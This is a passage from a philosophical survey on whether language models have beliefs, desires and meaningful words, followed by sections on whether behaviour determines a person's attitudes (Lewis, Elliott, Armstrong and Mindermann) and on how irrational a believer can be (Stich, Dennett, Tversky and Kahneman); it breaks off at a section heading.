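As Chalmers says, it takes very little to have quasi-beliefs. A robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout. In the blog post *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, Congdon (2025) complains that even ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s that turned users' remarks into questions, could quasi-desire to know more about them. The term therefore doesn't capture the difference in kind that Congdon senses between ELIZA and a modern chatbot. Congdon also points out that a request to play a villain can reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs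 at once, which suggests that they are predictions about a character more than states of mind. This second objection is weaker, because an interpreter who takes the request into account can ascribe a quasi-desire to play the part, just as we assume that an actor playing Macbeth wants to perform the role and doesn't share Macbeth's ambitions.

The stipulation postpones the question of whether a quasi-belief is a belief, which we may eventually need to answer. Some philosophers think that we harm a being when we frustrate its desires. If they are right, it matters whether quasi-desires count as desires, which the definition doesn't settle.

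*Three frameworks for AI mentality* (2026) suggests asking to what degree a language model has beliefs, rather than whether it has them. It proposes that belief varies along several dimensions, so a person, a chatbot and a simpler machine can differ greatly without any sharp line between real beliefs and imitations. The article treats belief and desire as "shallow" concepts, meaning that whether they apply to a system depends relatively little on how it works inside. A follower of Fodor would reject that classification and would want to know how the chatbot works inside before judging to what degree it has beliefs.

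### The argument from rationality

In *Why ChatGPT doesn't think*, Stoljar and Zhang (2024) argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is rational, because thinkers are rational by nature. But they also argue that if ChatGPT thinks, it is not rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence. Both claims can be true only if ChatGPT doesn't think, so they conclude that it doesn't.

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026) set out Stoljar and Zhang's argument in *How LLMs Might Think*. In this argument, an inference is correct if the premises entail or support the conclusion, and a thinker is rational if most of its inferences are correct. Stoljar and Zhang hold that any premises ChatGPT had would concern patterns in English text. "Paris" may often follow the words "The capital of France is", but that alone is a poor reason for a conclusion about France. To support the claim that thinkers are rational,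 Stoljar and Zhang imagine a creature whose beliefs never support one another. They say it would be better to conclude that the creature isn't thinking than that it thinks so badly. They claim only that thinkers are mostly rational, which allows for ordinary human biases.

Gottlieb and colleagues reply that bad inferences are still inferences. A maths teacher who finds one in a pupil's work doesn't conclude that the pupil made no inference. Gottlieb and colleagues find the same result in several theories of inference, including Cameron Buckner's, which covers animals. In his example, lions have learned that they can safely attack a giraffe stuck in a sandy riverbed. A lioness who attacks when the sand is slightly too shallow to trap the giraffe has judged badly, but she has still made a judgement. Since inferring is a kind of thinking, ChatGPT would still be thinking if it made irrational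 inferences.

The objection that every bad inference is a piece of thinking doesn't quite refute Stoljar and Zhang's argument. They could agree and still deny that anything could make only bad inferences, much as Davidson denied that an interpreter could find a speaker wrong about nearly everything. But the imaginary creature is never right, so it supports a weaker principle than the argument needs, since their definition of rationality requires a thinker to be right most of the time. They also concede that ChatGPT's conclusions might be about words as well, in which case its inferences could be correct. The argument would then not rule out that ChatGPT thinks, though only about text.

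Even that restriction is doubtful, because Othello-GPT shows that a network can learn from a sequence of symbols to represent the process that produced them, whether or not its internal representation of the board amounts to a belief.

Gottlieb and colleagues suspect that if language models think at all, they do so purely by association, as when hearing "salt" makes someone think of pepper. Such thinking would be neither rational nor irrational. They distinguish inference from association by what can change the transition from one thought to another. We can alter an inference by giving reasons against it, but an association responds only to other kinds of intervention. They claim that every transition in a language model is like an association in this respect. However, chatbots sometimes withdraw a claim after a good objection, and this view needs to explain how association could produce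 that behavior.

### Words without intentions

*The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (Hattiangadi and Schoubye, 2025) argues that words used on a given occasion have a literal meaning only if the speaker has certain intentions, and that language models lack those intentions.

Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window", thinking she sees the animal. Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat and assumes she is talking about that. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that what she said is still false, so her intention must have settled which kind of bat she was talking about. "There is something in the boot" is about footwear in Canadian English but may be about a car in British English, and which variety is being used depends on the speaker. They extend the point to all language, because marks and sounds mean nothing by themselves and any set of them could belong to endlessly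 many possible languages. Intentions alone aren't enough, since a speaker also has to follow her community's conventions, but without intentions nothing would determine which conventions apply.

One could reply that a chatbot borrows its meanings from people, as we borrow the name "Shakespeare" from earlier speakers. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer that borrowing still depends on someone's intentions. If Sita only repeats a stranger's remark about a bat, she means whichever kind of bat the stranger meant. A chatbot has learned from millions of writers who used "bat" in both senses, so it is unclear whose intention it would borrow.

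Slips of the tongue suggest that words can have a meaning their speaker didn't intend. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) discusses a doctor who accidentally says something other than what the doctor meant. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could respond that the doctor at least intended to speak English.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's case against intentions in language models is more vulnerable. It relies partly on the claim that the models learn only from text and so have no information about the things that words refer to. Goldstein and Levinstein point out that cats cause people to write about cats, so a causal chain runs from the animals to the network. They add that some models now process images as well as text. Suppose that a chatbot writes "A bat is stuck in the window" in a story and, when a reader asks what the characters should do, suggests turning off the lights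 so that the bat can find its way out. An interpretationist would call this an excellent reason to think the chatbot intended to write about the animal. To reject this reasoning, Hattiangadi and Schoubye need an independent argument that such behaviour isn't enough for intentions, so their conclusion about meaning presupposes an answer to the question about minds.

### Chatbots as props

Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, explains how people can learn so much from chatbots if the text chatbots produce is meaningless. Mallory compares conversation with a chatbot to a game of make-believe. On this view, the text is literally meaningless, but within the game it has a meaning, and the chatbot is a character who says it.

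Objects can be props in games of make-believe whatever their makers intended. A banana, for example, can serve as the dagger that kills Caesar. Make-believe can also teach us about the real world. When someone tells us that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot, we imagine Italy as a boot and learn where the town is. Similarly, when Siri answers a question about the capital of Burkina Faso with "Ouagadougou", we can imagine that someone has told us so, and learn what the capital is.

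Joseph Weizenbaum, who created the chatbot ELIZA, was alarmed when his secretary began a conversation with it and asked him to leave the room. He concluded that even a simple program could induce delusions in normal people. Mallory thinks it more reasonable to suppose that the secretary, who had watched Weizenbaum work on ELIZA for months, imagined an intelligent listener while knowing there wasn't one.

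*Three frameworks for AI mentality* objects that users can't easily maintain this attitude towards products designed to seem human. It cites a survey of more than 3,000 people in seventy countries, about a third of whom had at some point believed that their chatbot was sentient or conscious. Mallory accepts that some users are deluded and claims only that delusion isn't the norm. The survey is compatible with that claim, though a third is a sizeable minority. The article also objects that role-play usually requires someone to play the role. This is a problem for the view that the chatbot itself is pretending, but in Mallory's account the user does the pretending and the chatbot is a prop, which doesn't need a mind.

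Dennett's criterion is a greater difficulty for Mallory's theory. If pretending that a chatbot has beliefs lets us predict its behaviour reliably and efficiently, Dennett would say that it does have them and that we needn't pretend. Mallory has to deny that predictive success is enough for belief. The theory also applies only to the chatbots that existed in 2023, and Mallory allows that later systems might have intentions of their own. Coding agents that make and follow plans are obvious candidates.

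### The premises in dispute

Lederman and Mahowald argue that when a chatbot appears to refer to something with a new name, such as "Tidewright", this is evidence that it has intentions, because a new name refers to something only if somebody intends it to. Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept a similar premise but deny that the chatbot has intentions, so they conclude that its use of the name refers to nothing. Repeating the example can't settle the disagreement, which requires independent evidence about the chatbot's intentions. In a similar dispute, Cappelen and Dever treat "it answered my question" as a plain observation, while Mallory treats it as a move in a game of make-believe.

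Experiments can help with some of the other disagreements. Stoljar and Zhang's argument depends on the claim that a system which learns from text can have beliefs only about text, and interpretability research bears directly on that claim. Goldstein and Levinstein would move towards a firmer verdict if they knew how stable a chatbot's apparent goals are when the wording changes. No experiment could decide between an interpretationist and someone who accepts only quasi-beliefs, because they can agree about everything a chatbot does and would do, yet disagree about whether fitting the interpretation is enough for belief. Both also assume that a chatbot's behaviour favours one interpretation over its rivals, but the same behaviour might fit two conflicting interpretations.

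## Whether behaviour determines one set of beliefs and desires

Mary takes her umbrella on Monday, leaves it at home on Tuesday and gets soaked. One interpreter could conclude that she dislikes getting wet and made a mistake on Tuesday by forgetting it. Another could suppose that each day she most wants, for its own sake, to make exactly the movements she makes. On that interpretation she maximised expected utility on both days, whatever she believed about the weather. We can rationalise any behaviour in this way, including the moves of a chess computer that loses every game.

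An odd belief would fit the behaviour just as well as an odd desire. In an example that Elliott takes from the philosopher Robert Williams, an "option-fatalist" is always certain that the only thing she can do is the thing she does. She always chooses the best of her options because she never thinks she has more than one.

Charity explains why nobody takes these interpretations seriously. People who have led ordinary lives have plenty of evidence that they could have acted otherwise, and a basic desire to bend one's elbow at 8.03 is as hard to understand as a craving for a saucer of mud. But Mary's behaviour does nothing to rule out such interpretations, so the interpreter has to rely on an assumption about what people are like. A weak assumption would be enough if every rival interpretation were this silly, but Lewis argued that some are harder to dismiss.

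### Three interpretations of one life

Lewis sketched the argument in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), and Elliott supplies numbers for it. Suppose Mary is a Bayesian ideal reasoner, and the interpreter knows everything she will ever experience and do, as well as what she would have done if her experiences had been different. Three possible worlds differ only in the private feelings of her friend Anna, who never shows them. Mary has the same experiences and does the same things in all three, from birth to death.

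The table gives three interpretations of Mary. The first number in each pair is her credence in that possibility, and the second is its utility for her.

| Interpretation | Anna dislikes her | Anna is indifferent | Anna is fond of her | Total credence | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.1, 3 | 0.2, 6 | 0.3, 9 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Second | 0.3, 7 | 0.3, 7 | 0, 5 | 0.6 | 7 |
| Third | 0.3, 9 | 0.2, 6 | 0.1, 3 | 0.6 | 7 |

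On the first interpretation, Mary thinks fondness is the most likely of the three possibilities and hopes for it. On the second, she rules out fondness and would like it least. On the third, she thinks dislike is the most likely and hopes for it. Her remaining credence of 0.4 goes to lives that would look different to her, and the interpretations agree about those. Each average weights the utilities by their credences, so the average for the first interpretation is (0.1 × 3 + 0.2 × 6 + 0.3 × 9) / 0.6 = 7.

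Mary would make the same choices on all three interpretations. Any experience compatible with one of the possibilities is compatible with them all, so nothing she learns can favour one over another. If she learned something that ruled out half of the other 0.4, conditionalisation would raise her credence in this life to 0.6 / 0.8 = 0.75 on every interpretation, and its average utility would still be 7. Nor can she bring about one possibility rather than another, since she does the same things in all three. The expected utility of her options depends only on her total credence in this life and its average utility, so every option is worth the same to her on each interpretation. Philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that all the admissible facts fit several conflicting ascriptions equally well.

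The problem extends beyond beliefs about hidden feelings, because most of our beliefs are about things outside our own experience. For any life in which Mary watches the rain, there is a possible life in which she is dreaming or perfectly deceived, and has the same experiences without any rain. We can therefore construct rival interpretations of her beliefs about rain in the same way. Williams described interpretations on which a person has almost no credence in anything outside her immediate surroundings and doesn't care about it.

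The argument doesn't depend much on the details of decision theory. Lewis used Jeffrey's version, but Williams obtained the same result for a theory that weighs only what an act would cause, and Elliott did so for a wide class of theories like Savage's. The argument does assume that Mary's basic desires never change. Suppose she gradually comes to care more about people she thinks are fond of her. The first interpretation would then predict that she will make growing sacrifices for Anna, and the second would not. Elliott doubts that desires change regularly enough to rule out most of the rival interpretations. He may be mostly right, though affection often responds to what we think other people feel.

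### What Karl would choose if he had fewer options

Ramsey and Savage seem to have proved the opposite, that suitable preferences fit only one set of credences and utilities. But their theorems take preferences as given, and the interpreter has to infer them from what people do. She would need to know what Karl would choose from any set of options, including pairs he will never face. Lewis's physical facts instead cover how Karl would behave if he had different evidence.

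Elliott uses a near-collision to show why this matters. Karl is cycling along a two-lane path when he sees another cyclist coming towards him in his lane. His first preference is to change lanes, his second is to continue and let the other cyclist go round him, and his third is to stop. He changes lanes, so the interpreter learns his first preference. To find out how he ranks the other two, she might ask what he would do if he couldn't change lanes. If he didn't know he couldn't, he would still try to change lanes. If he did know, he might conclude that the other cyclist couldn't change lanes either, and so he would stop. Stopping would be sensible given his new beliefs, but it would wrongly suggest to the interpreter that he had preferred stopping to continuing all along.

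The problem is less serious for small changes, as Elliott accepts. When a waiter tells a diner that the soup is unavailable, the diner's opinion of the pasta stays much the same, so the next choice is good evidence of how the diner ranked the rest of the menu. But the theorems require rankings of a huge range of options. Suppose Karl has a hundred options and the interpreter wants to compare the 83rd and the 84th on his list. Karl would have to learn that he could no longer do any of the other 98 things, such as singing a Springsteen ballad. He would then have to rethink how the world works, and his choice would be little evidence of his present preferences.

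Evidence that narrows Karl's choice will also change his other beliefs, because he can't learn only that he will do one of two things. Real experience always brings particular sights and sounds with it. Giving him more power wouldn't help the interpreter either. If he could make any proposition true, he would always pick the possible world he ranks highest, and the interpreter would learn hardly anything about how he ranks the rest. Elliott concludes that behaviour doesn't determine even a person's preferences, so there is more underdetermination than Lewis's argument showed. The theorems still describe how preferences are related to credences and utilities, but the interpreter can't use them to infer beliefs and desires from behaviour.

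### Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's trilemma

In *Radical interpretation and decision theory*, Hattiangadi and Stefánsson (2021) argue that the interpreter would fail even if she could learn an agent's preferences from behaviour. In their view, every existing theorem either does not determine the agent's credences, applies to no real person, or relies on facts that the interpreter could not get from physics.

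Jeffrey's theorem does not determine a unique set of credences. If we give a trivial truth a utility of 0, preferences fix the product of a proposition's credence and its utility, apart from the choice of unit, but they don't fix either one separately. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson imagine a woman called Karla who considers the proposition that it will snow in London in December and she will have a successful career, and the same proposition with Copenhagen in place of London. Surely she could be more confident of one than of the other.

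Suppose that Karla would enjoy the snow more in London. One interpreter gives the London proposition a credence of 0.25 and a utility of 4, and the Copenhagen proposition a credence of 0.3 and a utility of 2. A second interpreter multiplies each proposition's credence by 1 + 0.2u, where u is its utility, and divides its utility by the same number. London then gets a credence of 0.45 and a utility of about 2.2, while Copenhagen gets 0.42 and about 1.4. The product of credence and utility is still 1 for London and 0.6 for Copenhagen. Karla's order of preference among all propositions also stays the same, as long as nothing she considers has a utility of −5 or below. But on the second interpretation she is more confident of snow and success in London than in Copenhagen, which reverses the order on the first.

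Hattiangadi and Stefánsson hold that we can reverse the order in this way for nearly any two logically independent propositions. This claim is too strong. If Karla valued two propositions equally, the second interpreter would multiply both credences by the same number, and Copenhagen would remain more likely. But the method works for many pairs that differ in value, and these are enough for their argument. The ambiguity would disappear if there were no limit to how good or how bad things could be for Karla, because the second interpreter would eventually have to multiply some credence by a negative number. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people have such limitless desires, and find it hard to see why anyone would need them to have beliefs.

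The problem is worse for Davidson, who used Jeffrey's theorem to identify which sentences a speaker holds true before working out what they mean. Suppose one interpretation gives two of Karla's sentences credences of 0.6 and 0.4, and another reverses the numbers. If she holds a sentence true when her credence in it is above 0.5, the interpretations disagree about which of the two she holds true. The principle of charity then requires one interpreter to look for a meaning that makes the first sentence true and the other to look for one that makes the second true, so uncertainty about her credences leads to uncertainty about what her sentences mean.

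Savage's theorem avoids this, but it applies to no real person because it requires preferences about constant acts, which have the same outcome whatever the state of the world. Haim Gaifman and Yang Liu later reduced the requirement to two such acts. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson reply that even one may be impossible. If Karla thinks a meteorite might soon kill everyone, she must have preferences about an act with the same outcome whether the meteorite strikes or humanity survives for another 200,000 years, and nobody can offer her such an act. Elliott points out that the difficulty depends on how many things someone cares about. A person who distinguished only two or three outcomes might well have, for each outcome, an act that guaranteed it. Most people care about far more than that, so Savage's theorem would at best help us interpret unusually simple creatures.

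Other theorists remove the ambiguity by adding information to Jeffrey's theory. Joyce adds facts about the agent's beliefs, but those are what the interpreter is trying to discover. Bradley adds preferences between conditional sentences. For example, Karla might prefer learning that if dinner is chicken, there will be white wine, to learning that if dinner is beef, there will be beer. We can observe whether she chooses chicken with wine over beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no choice would reveal which conditional she prefers.

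They conclude that an argument from decision theory to interpretationism is very unlikely to succeed. Elliott replies that Lewis never made that argument. The axioms of these theorems are sufficient for a representation but not necessary, and Lewis never expected preferences to determine beliefs without considerations of evidence and charity. This is a good defence of Lewis, but the trilemma remains an objection to Davidson's first step and to the view that preferences alone define credences. The defence also means that Lewis must rely mostly on his other constraints to determine what an agent believes.

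### An agent of unknown rationality

Lewis's argument assumed that Mary was perfectly rational. A similar problem arises when an interpreter doesn't know how rational her subject is, and *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann 2017) showed that it is worse in one respect. The interpreter in the paper is a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour, which is called inverse reinforcement learning. Most such systems are designed on the assumption that people choose well apart from random slips. But real mistakes are often systematic, and a system designed this way will mistake them for desires.

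Armstrong and Mindermann make the problem as easy as possible by giving the machine, in advance, a full description of what a person would do in every situation. The machine then has to explain this behaviour with a reward function and a planner. The reward function assigns a number to each act in each situation and represents what the person wants. The planner turns any reward function into behaviour, so it includes all the person's intelligence, biases and errors. The paper's first theorem is that any reward function can explain any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The one-line proof is that one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward function is.

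Preferring simple explanations, as scientists often do, does not solve this problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some absurd explanations of Mary's behaviour are about as simple as any explanation can be. She might want nothing and act as she does regardless. She might want to do exactly what she does, and always do what she wants. Or she might want to avoid doing each thing she does, and always choose what she likes least.

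These explanations are simple because they add almost nothing to the behaviour itself. Any complete explanation of what Mary does can be used to calculate what she does, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. A few more lines turn that program into any of the absurd explanations. A sensible explanation can therefore be at most slightly shorter than the absurd ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is probably much longer. They mention an experiment in which thinking of the last digits of their social security number changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible planner would need details like these about every bias. The claim that a sensible explanation is much longer is a conjecture, since nobody has a precise definition of one.

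Armstrong and Mindermann prove that simplicity cannot distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite, provided complexity is measured in a reasonable programming language, one in which reversing a sign takes little code. Suppose Mary wants to stay dry and usually chooses well. The opposite explanation reverses all her desires and how she chooses, so that she wants to get wet but usually chooses whatever serves that desire worst. Both explanations predict the same behaviour and are about equally complex. A machine that acted on the wrong one could do great harm. Using an earlier theorem, they show that whatever the machine does, some reward function fits the person's behaviour and makes the loss at least half the worst possible.

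This result challenges Dennett's idea that a belief is real if it belongs to an efficient description of behaviour. He can reject the explanation that Mary wants to do exactly what she does, because an observer can't use it to predict her next act without already knowing what it will be. The reversed explanation is harder to exclude, since it predicts new behaviour exactly as well as the sensible one. Dennett's strategy excludes it only because he tells the observer to assume that the system is rational.

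People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that we must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that we did not learn from observation. They call these assumptions normative because they concern which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Lewis's principle of charity is one such assumption. Their result supports his view that an interpreter needs something like charity, and it refutes the idea that a preference for simple theories could replace it.

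### Whose standards of reasonableness?

If Anna has been warm and helpful for thirty years, a reasonable person in Mary's position would think Anna was fond of her and would be glad of it. Under the principle of charity, we therefore choose the first interpretation in the table. We also reject the interpretation that Mary wants to get wet and always fails.

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson object that the interpreter can't apply charity until she knows what evidence Mary has, how Mary understands it and what she believed before she had it. Those are facts about Mary's mind, so the method seems circular. Elliott answers that the interpreter can work out all of them together. A brain state that round things usually cause is a good candidate for the experience of seeing something round, but a worse one if it doesn't also lead to the beliefs and actions we would expect from someone who had seen something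 round. The interpreter looks for an assignment of experiences, beliefs and desires that fits the whole network of causes and effects, much as one solves several equations at once. This answers the charge of circularity, but more than one assignment may fit. Lewis offered no proof in 1974 that his constraints allow only one.

Another difficulty is that people differ about what is reasonable. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson think that three charitable people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would undoubtedly interpret Karla in three different ways. Armstrong and Mindermann cite supporting research. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour. In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles in which many people break Savage's axioms. Their subjects disagreed about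 which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

Lewis could reply that charity belongs to a theory of persons that we all share, and that the theory is vague in places. For these studies, that reply is plausible. Someone can be unsure what is rational in the Allais paradox and still be sure that Mary would rather her friend liked her. Such disagreement leaves some of her attitudes unsettled, but it doesn't bring back the worst interpretations. The problem for charity would be more serious if the subject were a creature whose evidence and needs were very unlike ours, because our shared theory would give the interpreter much less guidance.

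### Limits on what anyone can believe or want

Lewis also proposed limits on the contents of attitudes. Something is "grue" if it is examined before a certain future date and is green, or is not examined by then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but we expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green, not grue. Lewis explained this by holding that some properties are more natural than others, in the sense that things which share them really are alike. Using unnatural properties counts against an interpretation. He applied the same idea to objects. Bruce the cat is a better candidate for something to think about than the cat-shaped chunk of changing matter that is always a few steps behind him, because only Bruce has a real boundary.

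These limits don't help us choose between the interpretations of Mary and Anna, because the interpretations all use the same contents and differ only in the numbers they assign to them. Those contents are as natural as any in ordinary life. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make the same point about the rival credences in Jeffrey's theory.

A limit on basic desires would help more. Few people would object to excluding one of Lewis's examples, a wish for a long life unless one was born on a Monday, and in that case for a life that lasts an even number of weeks. The desire in the third interpretation of Mary is harder to exclude, because a person could want her friend to dislike her, perhaps out of guilt. An interpreter who bans such desires outright will misunderstand the few people who have them. Lewis treated his limits as presumptions, which other facts can outweigh. But every fact about Mary's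 behaviour and evidence fits all three interpretations, so nothing can outweigh the presumption, even if she does want her friend to dislike her.

### Looking inside

The missing facts might be inside Mary's head. Comparing her with other people, as Lewis proposed for Karl the secret fool, wouldn't help, because Elliott's argument is about a perfectly typical human being. But if Mary has separate states for belief and desire, as the robot Robo does, the interpreter can ask what she would do if one of them changed and the other didn't.

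This does separate the first two interpretations. Combining the first's credences with the second's utilities gives the life with Anna an average utility of 6, while the reverse combination gives 4.5. States that differ in this way could lead to different choices, so facts about how the states combine could in principle show which interpretation is right.

The third interpretation also passes the test. Combining its credences with the first interpretation's utilities gives 5, and so does combining its utilities with the first's credences. It differs from the first only in that "fond" and "dislikes" are swapped in both her beliefs and her desires, so every combination of states would affect her behaviour exactly as before. Robo's engineers didn't have this problem because they could use its preferences about everything, while behaviour reveals at most some preferences among options.

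Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which the inner workings matter even more. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house, which beats everything he could have except four tens. Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, which ends the hand, and the winner takes the money. She may want the money and estimate from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be in love with Bob, want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confidence that he has the tens. Here the two desires are exact opposites, yet each makes calling rational.

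If Alice were a program, we could read her code. One version would calculate her chance of winning from the cards and call if it were above a half. The other would calculate it from Bob's behaviour and call if it were below a half. The difference is obvious as long as the variables mean what their names suggest, but the parts of a brain or a neural network aren't labelled. In practice we would watch Alice play other hands, including some in which she already knew Bob's cards. Armstrong and Mindermann note that we would also need many normative assumptions to interpret those hands.

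Representationalists can also ask what information a state carries. If the inner state involved when Mary thinks about Anna's feelings is also active whenever she sees other people being openly affectionate, that is a reason to think it represents fondness and not dislike. An interpretationist like Lewis can use this fact too, since he counts the causes of her inner states as part of their role, but someone who wants to infer beliefs from behaviour alone can't.

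### How much indeterminacy to accept

We could also accept that there is sometimes no fact about which interpretation is correct. Lewis thought this might be true of the confused desires of a compulsive thief. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson also allow it when a person's attitudes, such as her beliefs about how many grains make a heap, are vague.

This can't be the whole answer to Lewis's argument. If we credited Mary only with the attitudes that all the well-fitting interpretations share, she would have a credence of 0.6 in living a certain sort of life and no definite opinion about whether Anna likes her. If we included the reversed explanation, she wouldn't even definitely want to stay dry. The interpretations also disagree about which possibility Mary finds more likely and which she prefers, so Davidson's comparison to two scales for one quantity doesn't fit them.

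Once we have used charity and the facts about Mary's inner states to exclude such rivals, the remaining indeterminacy may be harmless. Perhaps nothing settles whether her credence in rain is 0.60 or 0.61. It may also be unsettled whether she left her umbrella behind on Tuesday because she was careless or because she didn't much mind getting wet. An interpreter who is willing to call some of Mary's behaviour a mistake will always face questions like the second one, and answering them requires some idea of how many mistakes a believer can make.

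## How irrational a believer can be

Mary would fall short of the Bayesian ideal even if she never forgot her umbrella. The probability axioms require her to give every logical truth a credence of 1 and to be no more confident of a claim than of anything that follows from it. An ideal reasoner is therefore certain of every theorem of logic, including those nobody has proved yet, a property philosophers call logical omniscience.

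In the 1981 essay *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, Stich (2011) shows why nobody expects a person to recognize everything their information entails. Oscar, a safety engineer, fails to halt an operation that ends in an explosion. His data logically entailed an equation that every competent engineer knows signals danger. But deriving it required a theorem that a Cambridge professor proved six months after the accident. Oscar therefore has an excellent excuse, which an ideal reasoner could never have because it would have derived the equation from the data.

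If only ideal reasoners have beliefs, then neither Oscar nor anyone else has any. But if we drop the ideal without replacing it, we can attribute beliefs to almost anything. An electrician once told Dennett that lightning always wants to find the best way to ground but sometimes gets tricked into taking a second-best path. The electrician had used this idea to work out how to protect a water pump. A lax enough standard would therefore let us say that lightning has beliefs and makes mistakes.

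In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), the philosopher Jonathan Bennett proposed that we may speak of thoughts and wants only when doing so unifies episodes that would otherwise seem unrelated. His rule excludes thermostats, but it doesn't specify how badly a believer can reason.

### Linda the bank teller and Allais's gambles

In 1983 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave 142 students a description of Linda, who is 31, single, outspoken and very bright, and who cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second option can't be more probable than the first. Yet 85 percent of the students chose it. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

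Stich (1985), in *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?*, describes a similar experiment and Kahneman and Tversky's explanation of it. On their account, people judge how well a personality profile fits each of two stereotypes, then average the results. Suppose they rate a profile's fit at 0.2 for the typical lawyer and 0.8 for the typical Republican. The average is 0.5, so they think the person is quite likely to be a Republican lawyer, even though they think the person is unlikely to be a lawyer.

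Critics suspect that the students understood the question differently than intended. Someone who reads both options may take "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. That reading can't explain the experiment with lawyers, in which one group judged the simple descriptions and another group judged the compound ones. But since nobody judged both, the experiment doesn't show that any one person's credences broke the axioms.

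Whether people are asked for percentages or counts also matters. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to estimate what percentage of the men in a health survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. About 65 percent of respondents gave a higher figure for the second group. When asked instead how many of 100 men belonged to each group, only 25 percent did. Many people apparently know the rule but apply it only when the question helps them picture one group inside the other.

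The economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known problem for expected utility as a theory of choice. Kahneman and Tversky tried a version of it on 72 people in 1979, with prizes in Israeli pounds. In one choice, 82 percent preferred 2,400 for certain to a gamble with a 33 percent chance of 2,500, a 66 percent chance of 2,400 and a 1 percent chance of nothing. In another, 83 percent preferred a 33 percent chance of 2,500 to a 34 percent chance of 2,400. Sixty-one percent had both preferences.

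No utilities fit that pair of preferences. If winning nothing has a utility of 0, the first preference requires u(2,400) to be greater than 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400). Subtracting 0.66u(2,400) from both sides leaves

0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500)

and the second preference requires exactly the opposite.

Theorists disagree about whether these people made a mistake. Someone who turns down a certain 2,400 and wins nothing may regret it so much that this outcome is worse than winning nothing in the other gamble. If we count the regret as part of the outcome, the two preferences are consistent. But if we may redescribe outcomes whenever a choice looks odd, no choice can break the axioms. Buchak and others think a rational person may care about the spread of possible results as well as their average. If they are right, the experiment is evidence against expected utility as a norm and does not show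 that the participants were irrational.

### Stich, Dennett and the lemonade seller

We would still say that the students had beliefs about Linda. Stich thinks that Dennett's theory can't account for this. Dennett had written that when someone doesn't behave as a rational agent would, we first look for something the person didn't know or an aim we hadn't suspected, and only later question the person's rationality. Stich replies with the example of a boy at a lemonade stand who gives him two cents too little change. Stich assumes that the boy isn't yet good at sums, not that he values quarters at 23 cents or wants to cheat him.

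Stich's other main example is a reasoning task devised by the psychologist Peter Wason. Experimenters show people four cards, each with one half covered. The visible halves show a circle on the left, no circle on the left, a circle on the right and no circle on the right. People are asked which covered halves they must see to know whether every card with a circle on the left also has one on the right. The answer is the card with a circle on the left and the card with none on the right, since only those could break the rule. Of 128 university students, five got it right. Many chose the two cards with visible circles, and Stich points out that they plainly believed this was the answer and defended it vigorously.

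In the 1970s Dennett held that when someone professes contradictory beliefs, "there is no coherent intentional description of such an impasse". Stich finds this ambiguous. The claim is true by definition if "intentional description" means a description of a perfectly rational system, but false if it means an ordinary description in terms of beliefs and desires, because we have no trouble describing the beliefs of a man who has miscalculated his bank balance.

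Dennett replied in *Making Sense of Ourselves* (1981) that such descriptions become less definite the more closely we examine the mistake. Suppose the lemonade costs 12 cents, and the boy takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. If he believes that a quarter is 25 cents, that the price is 12 and that 25 minus 12 is 13, and he wants to give the right change, he should hand back 13. At least one of these ascriptions must be wrong, but perhaps nothing about him settles which. He may have briefly believed that 25 minus 12 is 11, or he may have thought he had picked up two more pennies. To explain the slip, we may have to study how he does arithmetic instead of asking what he believes.

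This is a good point about the moment of the slip, but we can still attribute other beliefs to the boy. He believes he has given the right change, and he will be surprised to hear otherwise. Stich accepts that some failures make us doubt an ascription. He imagines Otto, whose job is to order an evacuation if a red light flashes. The light flashes and Otto does nothing. He later insists that he had memorised the instruction, saw the light and was paying attention, but that it never occurred to him to order the evacuation. We would not accept this, and would look for a hidden motive or doubt that he had ever learned the instruction.

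Dennett and Stich both think that belief is incompatible with very bad reasoning, but they draw the line by different standards. Dennett's standard is what a rational agent would believe and do. Stich thinks we ascribe beliefs on the assumption that other people are like us. We readily ascribe belief in the wrong answer to Wason's task because we can imagine getting it wrong ourselves, but we can't imagine being Otto.

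Stich also rejects an argument, which he finds hinted at in Dennett's work, that evolution must have made believers nearly rational because true beliefs help creatures survive. John Garcia and his colleagues gave rats food or water with a distinctive flavour and then made them ill with radiation. After a single episode, the rats avoided that flavour. Other laboratories found the same result even when the radiation came as much as 12 hours after the meal. If the rats believed that what they ate or drank had made them ill, they were wrong. Stich suspects that most illnesses in wild rats don't come from food with a distinctive flavour either, so the habit would usually mislead them. It could still help them survive, because avoiding a harmless food does a rat little harm, while eating poison a second time may kill it.

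### Asking for less than perfection

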